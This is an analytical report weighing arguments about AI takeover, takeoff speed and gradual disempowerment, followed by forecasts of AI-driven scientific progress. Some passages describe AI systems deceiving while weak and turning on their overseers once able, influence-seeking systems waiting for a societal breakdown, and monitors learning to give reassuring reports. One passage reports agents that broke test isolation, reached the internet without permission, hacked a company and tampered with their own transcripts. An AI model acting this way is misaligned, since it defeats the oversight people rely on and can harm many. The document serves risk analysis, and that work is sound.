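Yudkowsky no longer rests his case on a fast takeoff. He and Nate Soares call one "decently likely" in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But they say their argument requires only that AIs keep improving, whether quickly or slowly, until they are better than people at forecasting and influencing events. They think possible critical thresholds make it more urgent to act but don't change the outcome.

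If their argument doesn't need speed, something else has to explain why people can't learn from their mistakes. The book's explanation is "the gap between before and after", in a passage Adler quotes in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and after it, the AI can do both. *AGI Ruin* attributes nearly all of the danger to this gap. Yudkowsky writes that if people could, after every catastrophe, go back four years and try again, they would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

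Somebody has to switch on the first AI that could take over, whatever the pace of progress, but practice on weaker systems may still be useful. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Collier argues that we will have more than one chance if progress is continuous, even if it is relatively fast. *Contra Collier on IABIED* disputes this, arguing that people might learn something from an AI that tries to take over and fails, but would still have no experience with one strong enough to succeed.

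Suppose an AI could take over the world if it scored 60 on the invented scale from the start of this report, where a competent professional scores 50. If ability jumps from 40 to 100, nobody works with an AI at 59. If ability grows continuously, people do work with one, and it is almost as capable as an AI at 61. What they learn from it should also apply to the AI at 61, unless the AI's behaviour changes at 60 even though its ability hardly does.

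Yudkowsky expects that change. An AI that understands its situation has a reason to behave well while it is weak and to stop doing so once it can win. Some problems, such as an AI seeing a real chance to kill and replace its programmers, may therefore first appear when it is too late to fix them. This argument does not need a sudden leap in ability, because the AI's behaviour can change suddenly when its ability passes a threshold.

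This is possible, but it is much more specific than the claim that AI will surpass us. It requires the AI to judge correctly when it can win, and earlier versions either to hide their intentions or to give warnings that people fail to use. The evidence so far is mixed. GovAI reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to take hacking tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. This supports Collier, because some dangerous behaviour appeared while people could still learn from it. But the safeguards failed, and we can't tell from a visible failure whether a more capable system would hide its intentions better.

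The argument also assumes that the world will still look much like today's when superintelligence arrives. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, by a former colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, points out that the argument proves that everyone will die only if this assumption holds. It might hold if superintelligence came very soon, or if weaker AIs had almost no effect. In a slow takeoff, weaker AIs could spend years improving alignment research, computer security and the monitoring of other AIs.

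*AGI Ruin* replies that an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop other people from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky expects that within two years of the first actor becoming able to destroy the world, five more will be able to as well. Hanson thinks close rivals keep the leader in check, but Yudkowsky thinks they are why a careful company can't simply wait. On his view, a slower takeoff gives someone careless more time to catch up.

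Yudkowsky thinks that more time would help. He considers two easier versions of the problem, one with a deadline but unlimited safe attempts, and one with a single attempt but unlimited time. He writes that either would still be a terrible threat by historical standards. A commenter on *The Problem*, another statement of MIRI's case, guesses that three years with nearly human-level AI would cut the risk of takeover to about a third, for example from 90 per cent to 30 per cent, or from 15 per cent to 5 per cent. If this is roughly right, speed increases the risk, but the argument for takeover does not depend on it.

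Collier would accept a version of the book that claimed only an unacceptably high chance of disaster. That weaker claim doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. For it to be certain that everyone will die, nearly all of the important problems would have to stay hidden or unsolved until an AI could take over, and the evidence doesn't establish that.

### Sotala's case for a decisive advantage without a fast takeoff

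Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, asks which skills an AI would need for a decisive advantage and how good it would have to be at each. A fast takeoff would be sufficient because the AI would then be far better than people at everything. But the AI only needs some form of attack that is stronger than humanity's defences. In Sotala's example, an AI is much better at biological warfare than people are at defending against it, and moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues, then uses legally bought drone factories to build its own infrastructure and take over what people have abandoned.

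Small advantages could matter a great deal because attack is often easier than defence. Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that defenders have to succeed every time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. If defenders stop 99 per cent of attacks, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has an 87 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Schneier also observes that society usually survives because attackers can't do enough damage, whereas Sotala's argument depends on one successful attack being enough.

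What the AI wants also affects how capable it must be. An AI with no interest in human survival could use methods that would defeat the goal of an AI programmed to make living people happy. But it would have to keep itself running afterwards, so it would normally have a strong reason not to attack if it depended on power stations staffed by humans. Sotala makes an exception for an AI that expects people to destroy it anyway and gambles on surviving.

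In a comment on the post, Vadim Kosoy adds that infrastructure will become more automated over time, making it easier for an AI to survive without people. A slower takeoff is therefore not necessarily safer. Twenty years spent automating power stations and factories would give defenders more time, but it would also remove one of the best reasons for an AI not to attack.

The argument's weak point is the attack itself. Collier reports that biologists are extremely sceptical that an AI could do the bioengineering in these scenarios without many rounds of slow physical experiments. In a slow takeoff, defenders could also use the extra years to improve vaccines and detection. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but GovAI explains that defenders might still lose because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and administer every dose of a vaccine.

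Sotala shows that a decisive advantage doesn't logically require a fast takeoff. How likely such an advantage is without a fast takeoff depends on the balance between attack and defence in a few fields, which Sotala doesn't try to measure in the post.

### What Grace and Bostrom's critics dispute

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) distinguishes two routes to takeover. Superhuman AI could destroy humanity quickly, or it could gradually gain power and resources. Many of Grace's objections are to the quick route.

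One objection is that human power doesn't come mainly from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat cleverer than any person should therefore not be able to do what takes a whole society.

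The best reply is that there would be more than one AI. GovAI estimates that OpenAI's computers could generate about ten trillion tokens, or pieces of words, a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, or 200 times the workforce of the Manhattan Project, though the true figure could be about ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes expert-level AI that costs no more to run than today's systems. It doesn't address another of Grace's questions, how much of that labour would go towards the AIs' own goals rather than the work their owners gave them.

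Grace also doubts that greater intelligence is enough to gain power, since money, allies, legal rights and other people's trust matter too. AIs might have none of these, and their earnings would probably go to their owners. This is a good objection to scenarios where an AI gains power by taking part in the economy. It has less force where an AI steals access or launches an attack, and it weakens as companies and governments give their AIs more authority.

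Grace then replaces "AI" with "corporation" throughout the argument. Corporations pursue goals that differ from everyone else's, and they can do things no individual can. Yet few people think corporations will end humanity. Anyone who accepts the argument for AI has to explain why AI is different. If the explanation is that AI improves much faster than a corporation, the argument depends on speed after all. I think a better answer, which holds however fast AI improves, is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders and would die in the catastrophe too.

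*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that Bostrom's reasons for expecting a fast takeoff assume what they are meant to prove. For example, Bostrom suggests that the distance between a very unintelligent person and Einstein may be tiny on the full scale of possible minds, but a short distance doesn't show that AI will cross it quickly. One commenter answers that any sensible measure of distance should have some connection to the time needed to cover it.

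Past cases give conflicting impressions. Chess programs took from the 1950s to 1997 to go from amateur to world-champion level, according to Grace. *AGI Ruin* cites AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. In a passage quoted below the *Critique*, Christiano says takeoff speed depends on how much better a new system is than the one before, and hardly at all on how long the training run lasts. The charge of circularity is fair against the argument for a takeoff lasting hours. It is weaker against the argument for fast growth over months or years, for which METR's measurements at Anthropic provide some independent evidence.

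### When people hold the lead

People using AI may become dangerous before AI itself does. In *Soft-hard takeoff*, Rice quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who finds it extremely implausible that humanity would face high-level AI without first having AI that could be decisive when used by ingenious, well-resourced people. Forethought treats a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate risk from a takeover by AI.

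Unlike the original argument, this version doesn't require the AI's goals to differ from its owner's, so successful alignment wouldn't prevent a takeover and could even help someone seize power. The technical lead can also be smaller, because a government already has soldiers, factories and legal authority, which an escaped AI would have to acquire.

The speed of AI progress still affects how far one group can get ahead of the others. GovAI argues that states, companies and parts of a government can restrain one another only while none is far better than the rest at planning and acting. An intelligence explosion could make a state's small lead in military research or operations decisive, particularly in cyberspace. People with secret access to the most advanced systems could also threaten institutions from within, for example by using AI to persuade key decision-makers.

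GovAI acknowledges that those checks could survive if rivals obtain the same technology, if AI helps defenders more than attackers, or if experiments, supply chains and regulation slow down even a superhuman system. Much the same limits apply to an AI acting for itself, but a government could overcome some of them more easily because it can order factories to be built and change the regulations.

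AI could also help a group gain power without a lead over its rivals. Seizing or keeping power normally requires the cooperation of many officials and soldiers. As a government automates their work, fewer people need to cooperate. This automation could happen gradually over decades.

The risk of war may depend more on how fast governments expect AI to improve than on how fast it does. GovAI warns that the prospect of a decisive lead could give rivals a reason to take or threaten pre-emptive action. A government that is six months behind might tolerate the gap if it expects progress to continue at today's pace. If it expects a tenfold speed-up, it may see the gap as equal to five years of progress at today's pace and decide to attack the leader's data centres first, even if the speed-up would never have happened.

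## Risk arguments that work at a gradual pace

Several arguments for existential risk don't depend on a sudden leap in AI capability or on a government expecting one. In these arguments, AI improves steadily, most people can see it happening, and no single system needs a decisive strategic advantage. The risk arises because people's control over AI grows too slowly or shrinks.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put this in a general form, which they call the capability-control gap:

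gap = AI capability − control capacity

Capability here means AI's ability to do things that have serious consequences. Control capacity is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, restrict and stop AI. The gap between the two widens whenever capability grows faster than control capacity, even if both grow smoothly.

They also warn that a widening gap does not prove that catastrophe will follow. The table shows why, using an imaginary scale on which safeguards are adequate if control at least equals capability.

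| Year | AI capability, growing by 4 a year | Control that starts high and grows by 3 a year | Control that starts low and grows by 4 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 30 | 140 | 130 | 130 |

In the third column, the safeguards are adequate for twenty years even though control loses ground every year, while in the last column they are never adequate even though control keeps pace. No existing scale measures both quantities, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge, so the formula can help organise an argument but can't give a probability.

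An argument for existential risk needs a reason why people would never recover after control fails. The paper counts three outcomes as existential: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the future. A collapse lasting centuries doesn't qualify if the survivors can eventually rebuild. Arguments about gradual risk tend to be much stronger on how the damage would happen than on why it would be permanent.

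### Getting what we can measure

Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like* describes two ways of losing control without a sudden leap. In the first, machine learning does best at goals that people can measure quickly, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that work. For example, it is easier to find out what persuades Bob to vote for Alice than to help him work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, and it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime.

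Companies, police forces and legislatures therefore give their AI systems measurable targets in place of what people want. For a while this works well and people get richer. But as the systems improve, they find ways to hit the targets without helping anyone. People notice and choose better targets. Eventually society becomes too complex for them to do this without AI, and the AI that helps them also has measurable targets. By then people no longer control where society is going, and there may never have been a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

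Suppose a police system can lower reported crime by ten for each unit of effort it spends on prevention, and by two for each unit it spends on discouraging complaints. A system that aims for fewer reports will prevent crime. If it then gets a little better at persuasion every year, the second figure eventually passes ten and the system switches to discouraging complaints. Past that threshold, actual crime goes up, but reported crime, the statistic that everyone watches, keeps falling smoothly and doesn't reveal the switch.

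The obvious objection is that institutions have always chased poor measures, and that laws, journalists and competitors have limited the damage. Christiano replies that these corrections depend on human reasoning, which would become steadily weaker compared with the systems it has to correct. The argument therefore requires very capable AI systems that are collectively better than people at persuasion, law and politics, though no single one has to be superintelligent.

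The outcome is existential only if it is permanent. People in this scenario may be alive and comfortable, but their values have become only one of many influences on society. If they could regain their influence after a bad century, their society would have been wealthy but very badly run.

Christiano's second scenario ends more violently. Training selects systems that score well, and an influence-seeking system has a reason to score well because doing so gains it more influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. It might instead produce systems that do roughly what people want before any of them is sophisticated enough to scheme. But if influence-seekers appeared, they would make themselves useful for years while the economy and the police came to depend on them.

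Society could eventually become unable to recover if many automated systems failed at once. Influence-seeking AI systems would then gain more from a breakdown than from good behaviour, and a war or natural disaster could trigger that breakdown. A society that handles small failures well might get no medium-sized failures as a warning.

This ending is more clearly existential, because the survivors would share the world with systems they could not get rid of. It also requires an extra premise about the goals of AI systems, much like the one in Yudkowsky's argument, whereas the first scenario requires only badly chosen targets. Neither scenario requires fast progress, though Christiano thinks it would make both problems worse. He is "scared even if we have several years". If takeoff is fast enough, he expects the same basic problems to arise inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world.

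### When institutions stop needing people

AI systems could also do exactly what their owners ask and still leave most people powerless. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues for this in roughly six steps.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these institutions can work without people.
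2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role.
3. Companies and governments that keep people in those roles lose out to those that don't.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to look after them, and people have less power to insist.
5. Losses in one area spread to the others. For example, companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.
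6. In the end people cannot command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps cannot even keep themselves alive.

None of these steps is about speed, but the second requires AI to replace workers, managers, officials, artists, soldiers and even friends. If AI stopped improving while employers still needed people for a third of these roles, people would keep much of their bargaining power. The argument therefore depends on very capable AI even more than Christiano's first scenario does.

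Some evidence supports the first step. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms mostly serve people because people have wages to spend. Oil states offer a partial test of what happens when a government needs its citizens less, and Kulveit and colleagues report that such states can become more independent of their citizens. This does not always happen. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Every oil state also still needs human soldiers and officials, so there is no historical example of a state that can do without people entirely.

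Redistribution is the natural remedy, but it solves only part of the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, nobody has to go hungry, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer needs them. Owning shares in AI companies may not protect people's influence either. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Aristocrats did not generally starve, though, so this precedent suggests that people could lose relative influence, not that they could lose the means to live.

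Kulveit and colleagues make the same distinction, between relative and absolute disempowerment. As an example of relative disempowerment, suppose people control 99 per cent of the economy, and their part grows by 3 per cent a year while the part that AI systems direct grows by 10 per cent. After a century people are 19 times as rich, and their income has never fallen, but they control only 12 per cent of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

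*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models how job losses could lead to absolute disempowerment, and concludes that much of the protection has to come late in the process, from meeting people's needs. Meeting those needs would prevent destitution but would not restore anyone's influence. Early experience could also mislead people about their prospects, because in one simplified model wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete.

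Absolute disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe if it led to extinction or never ended. The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a personal estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. In Critch's scenario, an economy that can run entirely without people ruins their environment or draws them into war.

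Whether relative disempowerment counts as an existential risk depends on the definition. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) propose using the term mainly for extinction, which would exclude a future in which humanity is rich but powerless. The broader definition includes that future if the loss of power is permanent. Many people who would fear extinction might accept comfort without influence, so it matters which outcome an author means.

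Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in scenarios of gradual disempowerment are far too passive. The scenarios include plenty of harmful feedback and hardly any corrective feedback. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička expects organised conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who lose out because of it. The outcome would differ between countries, which makes global, permanent disempowerment less likely.

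This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly. It is a weaker reason to expect them to win, since Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes also work only while the employer needs the strikers. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when AI has replaced few people and the case for resisting looks weakest.

### Many small harms and one shock

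Even without superintelligence, AI might be enough to bring down an already fragile society. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" catastrophe, which a single superintelligent system causes abruptly, with an "accumulative" one, in which many AI systems cause moderate harms that make one another worse. Together, these harms weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived.

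This case is like the earlier levee example, except that the levee sinks instead of the water rising. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 100, and accumulated harms reduce that capacity by 4 every year. In year 12 it can still absorb 52, so a shock of size 50 does little lasting damage. A year later it can absorb only 48, and the same shock is more than it can withstand.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer believe official information are hard to organise. Governments are too busy with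 their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

This argument doesn't require superintelligence or AI with goals of its own. Several of the things it describes already exist in milder forms, including the AI-assisted cyberattacks of 2026. It does require harms to build up faster than people repair them, and nobody has measured whether they do. Kasirzadeh accepts that the model is complex and calls for simulations and for monitoring that could detect a society approaching its limit.

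The financial crisis of 2008 followed a similar course. Risky mortgages accumulated for years, and then the failure of Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, set off a worldwide panic. But governments and central banks were still working and could rescue the banks, and the world economy was growing again within two years. A failure in one system is usually recoverable if another system is healthy enough to help. In the 2040 scenario, the institutions that could help are in trouble too. That makes the scenario more dangerous than 2008, but it also requires more things to go wrong at once.

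Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, so a collapse in 2040 might also be temporary. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread to every country, but not that the damage would be permanent, because economies recovered. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that people live in very different places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. On this evidence, the accumulative argument makes a good case for a global catastrophe but a poor one for an existential catastrophe. A global catastrophe could still contribute to an existential one, because the influence-seekers in Christiano's second scenario would be waiting for a shock to a weakened society.

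### Misuse without a leap

People who want to kill large numbers of others usually lack the expertise. Swoboda and colleagues describe misuse as a separate pathway to existential risk, in which AI follows the instructions of a dangerous user. The argument, which mainly concerns pathogens, has three premises: some people would cause mass death if they could, AI will give many more of them the necessary knowledge, and defences will not improve enough to compensate.

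This could work without a leap, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 30,000 people have the skills to make a dangerous pathogen, and one person in ten million would use those skills to kill as many people as possible. The expected number of people with both the skill and the intent is 0.003, so there is almost certainly nobody. If AI no better than an existing expert gradually extends the skill to 30 million people, the expected number rises to three, and there is about a 95 per cent chance of at least one.

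The premise about knowledge is the hardest to establish. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which a system for designing medicines instead generated thousands of possible chemical weapons, but a design is far from a working weapon. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that the relevant measure is "uplift", the difference between what people achieve with AI and what similar people achieve with ordinary sources. Better answers to written questions don't show that anyone would succeed in a laboratory. If practical skill is the main obstacle, AI might extend the ability to thousands more people rather than millions.

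A slower pace gives defenders more time here too, for example to start screening orders for dangerous materials. Companies can also restrict their models, but this gains little time while openly available models are so close behind.

Of these arguments, misuse requires the least capable AI, but it falls well short of showing an existential outcome. A pandemic could kill billions without causing extinction, and the survivors might rebuild. A commenter on a 2017 essay about AI risk suggests that a fairly simple program could "kill everybody" by helping someone create new viruses in large numbers, but doesn't explain how the viruses would reach every isolated community. Without such an explanation, misuse is a strong argument for a terrible catastrophe, which would be existential only if something else prevented recovery.

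### Would people not step in?

The strongest objection to all these arguments is that slow change gives people many chances to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a version of this objection that they call the checkpoints argument. Before a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it gain access to terrible weapons and then fail to switch it off. They could stop at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, advises against building a doomsday computer in the first place.

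AlexMennen's 2017 essay *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* gives further reasons for optimism about a slower route. An AI could become capable of overpowering humanity before it could program well enough to start an intelligence explosion. But its lead over people would be smaller, so it would be more likely to fail and easier to contain. Several AIs would probably reach that level, and perhaps none could dominate the others. AlexMennen adds that such risks would be more predictable and easier to deal with at the last minute, so early work might concentrate on intelligence explosions.

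AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* points out that a car's stopping distance includes the distance it covers before the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes may not be enough. Gradual AI progress gives people plenty of time to react, but it doesn't guarantee that their response will work, which is the concern in the replies to the checkpoints argument.

Competition is the main reason people might not stop AI development, even if gradual progress gives them checkpoints at which they could. Suppose there are ten checkpoints, and people have a 30 per cent chance of stopping at each. If the chances are independent, they have a 97 per cent chance of stopping at one of them. But if the same rivalry between companies and countries determines the outcome at every checkpoint, the overall chance could be as low as 30 per cent, the same as with a single checkpoint.

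In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked AI companies to pause development for six months, and no leading laboratory did. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that we can't rely on these laboratories to act responsibly when far more is at stake. That is a fair conclusion about voluntary restraint, but the failed pause is weaker evidence about what laws could achieve. Countries compete too, though, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that if only some of them limit AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies will be those where people have the least influence.

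Lock-in is a separate problem, because people who pass a checkpoint may be unable to go back. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined society delegating its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People would then have no other way of getting the work done, and the system could stop them from reversing the decision. A less powerful system could also be hard to remove. An organisation may have the legal right and the physical means to switch off its AI, but be unable to run a hospital or payment network without it.

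The supply of skilled workers may even shrink before AI is ready to replace them. If students expect AI to do a job in ten years, fewer of them will train for it, and employers will have fewer people to fall back on. Sienicki and Sienicki note that independent backup systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed procedures can all make it easier to stop using AI. But somebody has to pay for these in advance, and a competitor who doesn't has lower costs.

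If lock-in is strong, it reverses AlexMennen's advice about timing. People can change course most easily while they have delegated little to AI, but that is also when they have the least evidence that they need to. A decade later, they may have the evidence but no practical way to change course.

Institutions are also slow. If companies release an important new system every six months and a regulator needs three years to write rules for it, the rules arrive six systems late. The delay does no harm if the old rules still cover the new systems, or if companies have to wait for approval. Aviation and medicine became much safer through that kind of regulation. But aviation regulators learned from crashes, which are obvious and easy to count, while a gradual loss of influence produces no such clear events.

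Climate change is a useful comparison because people noticed it in time. Kasirzadeh uses it as an example of many small contributions adding up to a grave danger. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since grown by more than half. Competition, dependence on existing infrastructure and slow negotiations contributed to this, even though the problem has an agreed measure and carbon dioxide can't try to influence policy, as an advanced AI might. Policy and cheaper clean energy have slowed the growth, so decades of warning did lead to a partial response. A similar response might be enough for some AI risks but too little for those that become irreversible at a threshold.

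The best counterargument is that AI can help with control. AI Impacts notes that AI will probably speed up the detection of risks as well as their creation. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that could represent people's interests at the speed of other AI systems. If each gain in capability improved monitoring and government enough, the capability-control gap would not have to widen. Christiano worries that the monitoring systems would face the same pressures as the systems they watch, and might learn to produce reassuring reports. People could check for this while they still understood the work well enough to do some of it themselves.

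## How much benefit comes from better reasoning alone

Dario Amodei (2024), the head of Anthropic, does not believe the benefit case's version of a sudden leap, in which a superintelligence cures every disease within months. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argues that experiments and hardware would slow down even a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He still forecasts the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. His definition of powerful AI, which he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*, includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.

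The essay applies the economic concept of marginal returns to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and Amodei similarly asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. In biology, the pace of cell growth, noisy data, the complexity of living things, and the bureaucracy around human trials all limit progress. These limits are firmest in the short run. Given time, researchers can sometimes get around one, for instance by replacing an animal test with one in a dish.

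The forecast for biology has four premises.

1. AI can do a biologist's whole job, including planning experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out.
2. A few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.
3. These discoveries are rare mainly because talent is scarce, so a large supply of better researchers could make them at least ten times as often.
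4. Experiments and clinical trials delay the results but don't cancel the gain.

The first premise requires a certain level of ability, but none of the four requires AI to reach it at a particular speed. Amodei expects AI's work on its own improvement to matter less than people imagine, because he thinks intelligence has diminishing returns. A critic in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the essay, objects that he gives no reason for AI to stop improving once it is slightly smarter than the smartest people. If the critic is right, the forecast is too cautious. If AI took longer to reach the level in the first premise, the cures would still come, but more people would die before they did.

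The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Amodei points out that the same few people often make several of the big discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many discoveries could have come years earlier. His example is CRISPR, which biologists knew of in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a gene-editing tool. The example is weaker than it looks, because nobody had shown by experiment that CRISPR was part of a bacterial immune system until 2007, and the editing tool followed in 2012. A cleverer reader of the early data might have guessed its function sooner, but some of those 25 years went on laboratory work that would still have been necessary.

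Amodei is very sceptical that AI could bring a hundred years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and need repeating. But he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten, which is consistent if each round of experiments has a minimum length but many can run side by side. He is less confident that AI can bring fast economic growth to poor countries, where corruption and weak institutions get in the way, and sees no strong reason to think it will favour peace or democracy.

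### A century in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought forecast more broadly that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They use the earlier growth equation with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, which economists estimated for the whole American economy. With these values, ideas get harder to find much faster than in the example of AI research, and research effort that grows by 4 per cent a year, roughly the historical rate, improves technology by 1.25 per cent a year.

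Progress at ten times that pace requires research effort to rise 21.5-fold at the start and then grow by 40 per cent a year. After a decade, effort would be about 600 times today's level. Including the initial jump, that averages nearly a doubling every year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could supply far more. When they wrote in 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI workers grow 25-fold a year. Their conservative scenario starts when AI's research effort equals that of all human researchers, and assumes no further growth in the size of training runs and no software feedback loop. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade. In their model, this produces more than three hundred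 years of progress.

So a century of technological progress in a decade requires fast, continuous growth in AI research labour, but not an intelligence explosion. If the same 600-fold increase took fifty years, technology would advance at a little over three times today's pace. The benefit would still be transformative over a working lifetime, and society would have much longer to adapt.

Research also needs laboratories, equipment and waiting, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that abundant thinking would let people choose the best experiments, get more out of old data and replace some physical tests with simulations. They conservatively assume that these requirements raise the necessary increase in AI research effort to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten-million-fold.

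A footnote crediting the economist Phil Trammell shows how much this depends on the form of the equation. Suppose that adding researchers leaves less useful work for each to do in parallel, so that every tenfold increase in their number adds the same amount to the pace of progress. A ten-million-fold increase then brings progress to only 13 times its normal pace by the end of the decade. The average pace over the decade is about seven times normal, which gives seventy years of progress in ten, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case is no longer clear on this assumption.

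They also point out that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest field, so a century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation even if medicine made none. That arithmetic is fair, but someone with Alzheimer's disease would get very little from a century of progress in mathematics, so the forecast could come true without most of the benefits people hope for.

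### The ten-year drug

In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave the name "thinkism" to the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, he imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears one day in 2045, and says that "not much" happens the next day. Nobody can work out how cells age by reading everything written about them so far, because the necessary data don't exist. Collecting the data takes time, since greater intelligence doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulations can run faster than biological processes, but somebody has to check them against living things, at the speed those processes actually run.

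As an example of thinkism, Kelly's essay quotes a scenario in which the new AI solves protein folding within hours. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, work that Forethought estimates would in some ways have taken experimenters millions of years. AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Kelly therefore underestimated how much a computer could get from existing data, but was right that the data had to be collected first.

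How much the objection matters depends on which stages of the work better reasoning can shorten. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with four years spent on thinking and six on trials. If AI does all the thinking instantly, development takes six years, which is about 1.67 times as fast. However intelligent the AI is, it can't do better than that unless it also shortens the trials.

Most drugs fail in trials, though, and better reasoning might help companies pick better candidates. As an invented example, suppose one candidate in three works and a company tries them one after another, so it needs three attempts on average.

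| What AI changes | Years per attempt | Average attempts | Years to a working drug | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 3 | 30 | 1 |
| Thinking becomes instant | 6 | 3 | 18 | 1.67 |
| Also, two candidates in three work | 6 | 1.5 | 9 | 3.3 |
| Also, trials take two years | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 10 |

The last row reaches Amodei's tenfold gain, mostly through fewer and shorter trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. If a cancer drug adds a few months of life, researchers need a huge study to detect the effect, while the benefit of a drug that cured most patients would be clear quickly. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months.

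The vaccines are a favourable example because volunteers catch the disease within weeks during a pandemic, so the difference between vaccine and placebo soon shows. A trial of a drug that delays dementia by ten years can't show the full effect in two years, however good the drug is. Amodei recognises this problem for drugs against ageing and hopes for animal or cell models that predict what happens in people. Researchers would have to validate those models first, which for a slow disease could take as long as a trial.

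The table also follows only one drug, while patients benefit when more new drugs come out each year, too. If AI finds ten times as many promising candidates and companies test them in parallel, ten times as many drugs come out after an initial six-year wait. This is how Amodei can expect both an unavoidable delay and an enormous acceleration. But unless trials get smaller, running ten times as many requires ten times as many volunteers, clinics and nurses, which better reasoning doesn't directly supply.

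### Weak links

Economists have a general version of Kelly's objection. They use the term "weak link" for an essential task that holds back everything else. Their standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, even though the rest of the shuttle was working.

Weak links help explain why past inventions had so little effect on the growth rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports two figures from Charles Jones, the economist behind the growth equation. An ordinary desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, both before and after computers.

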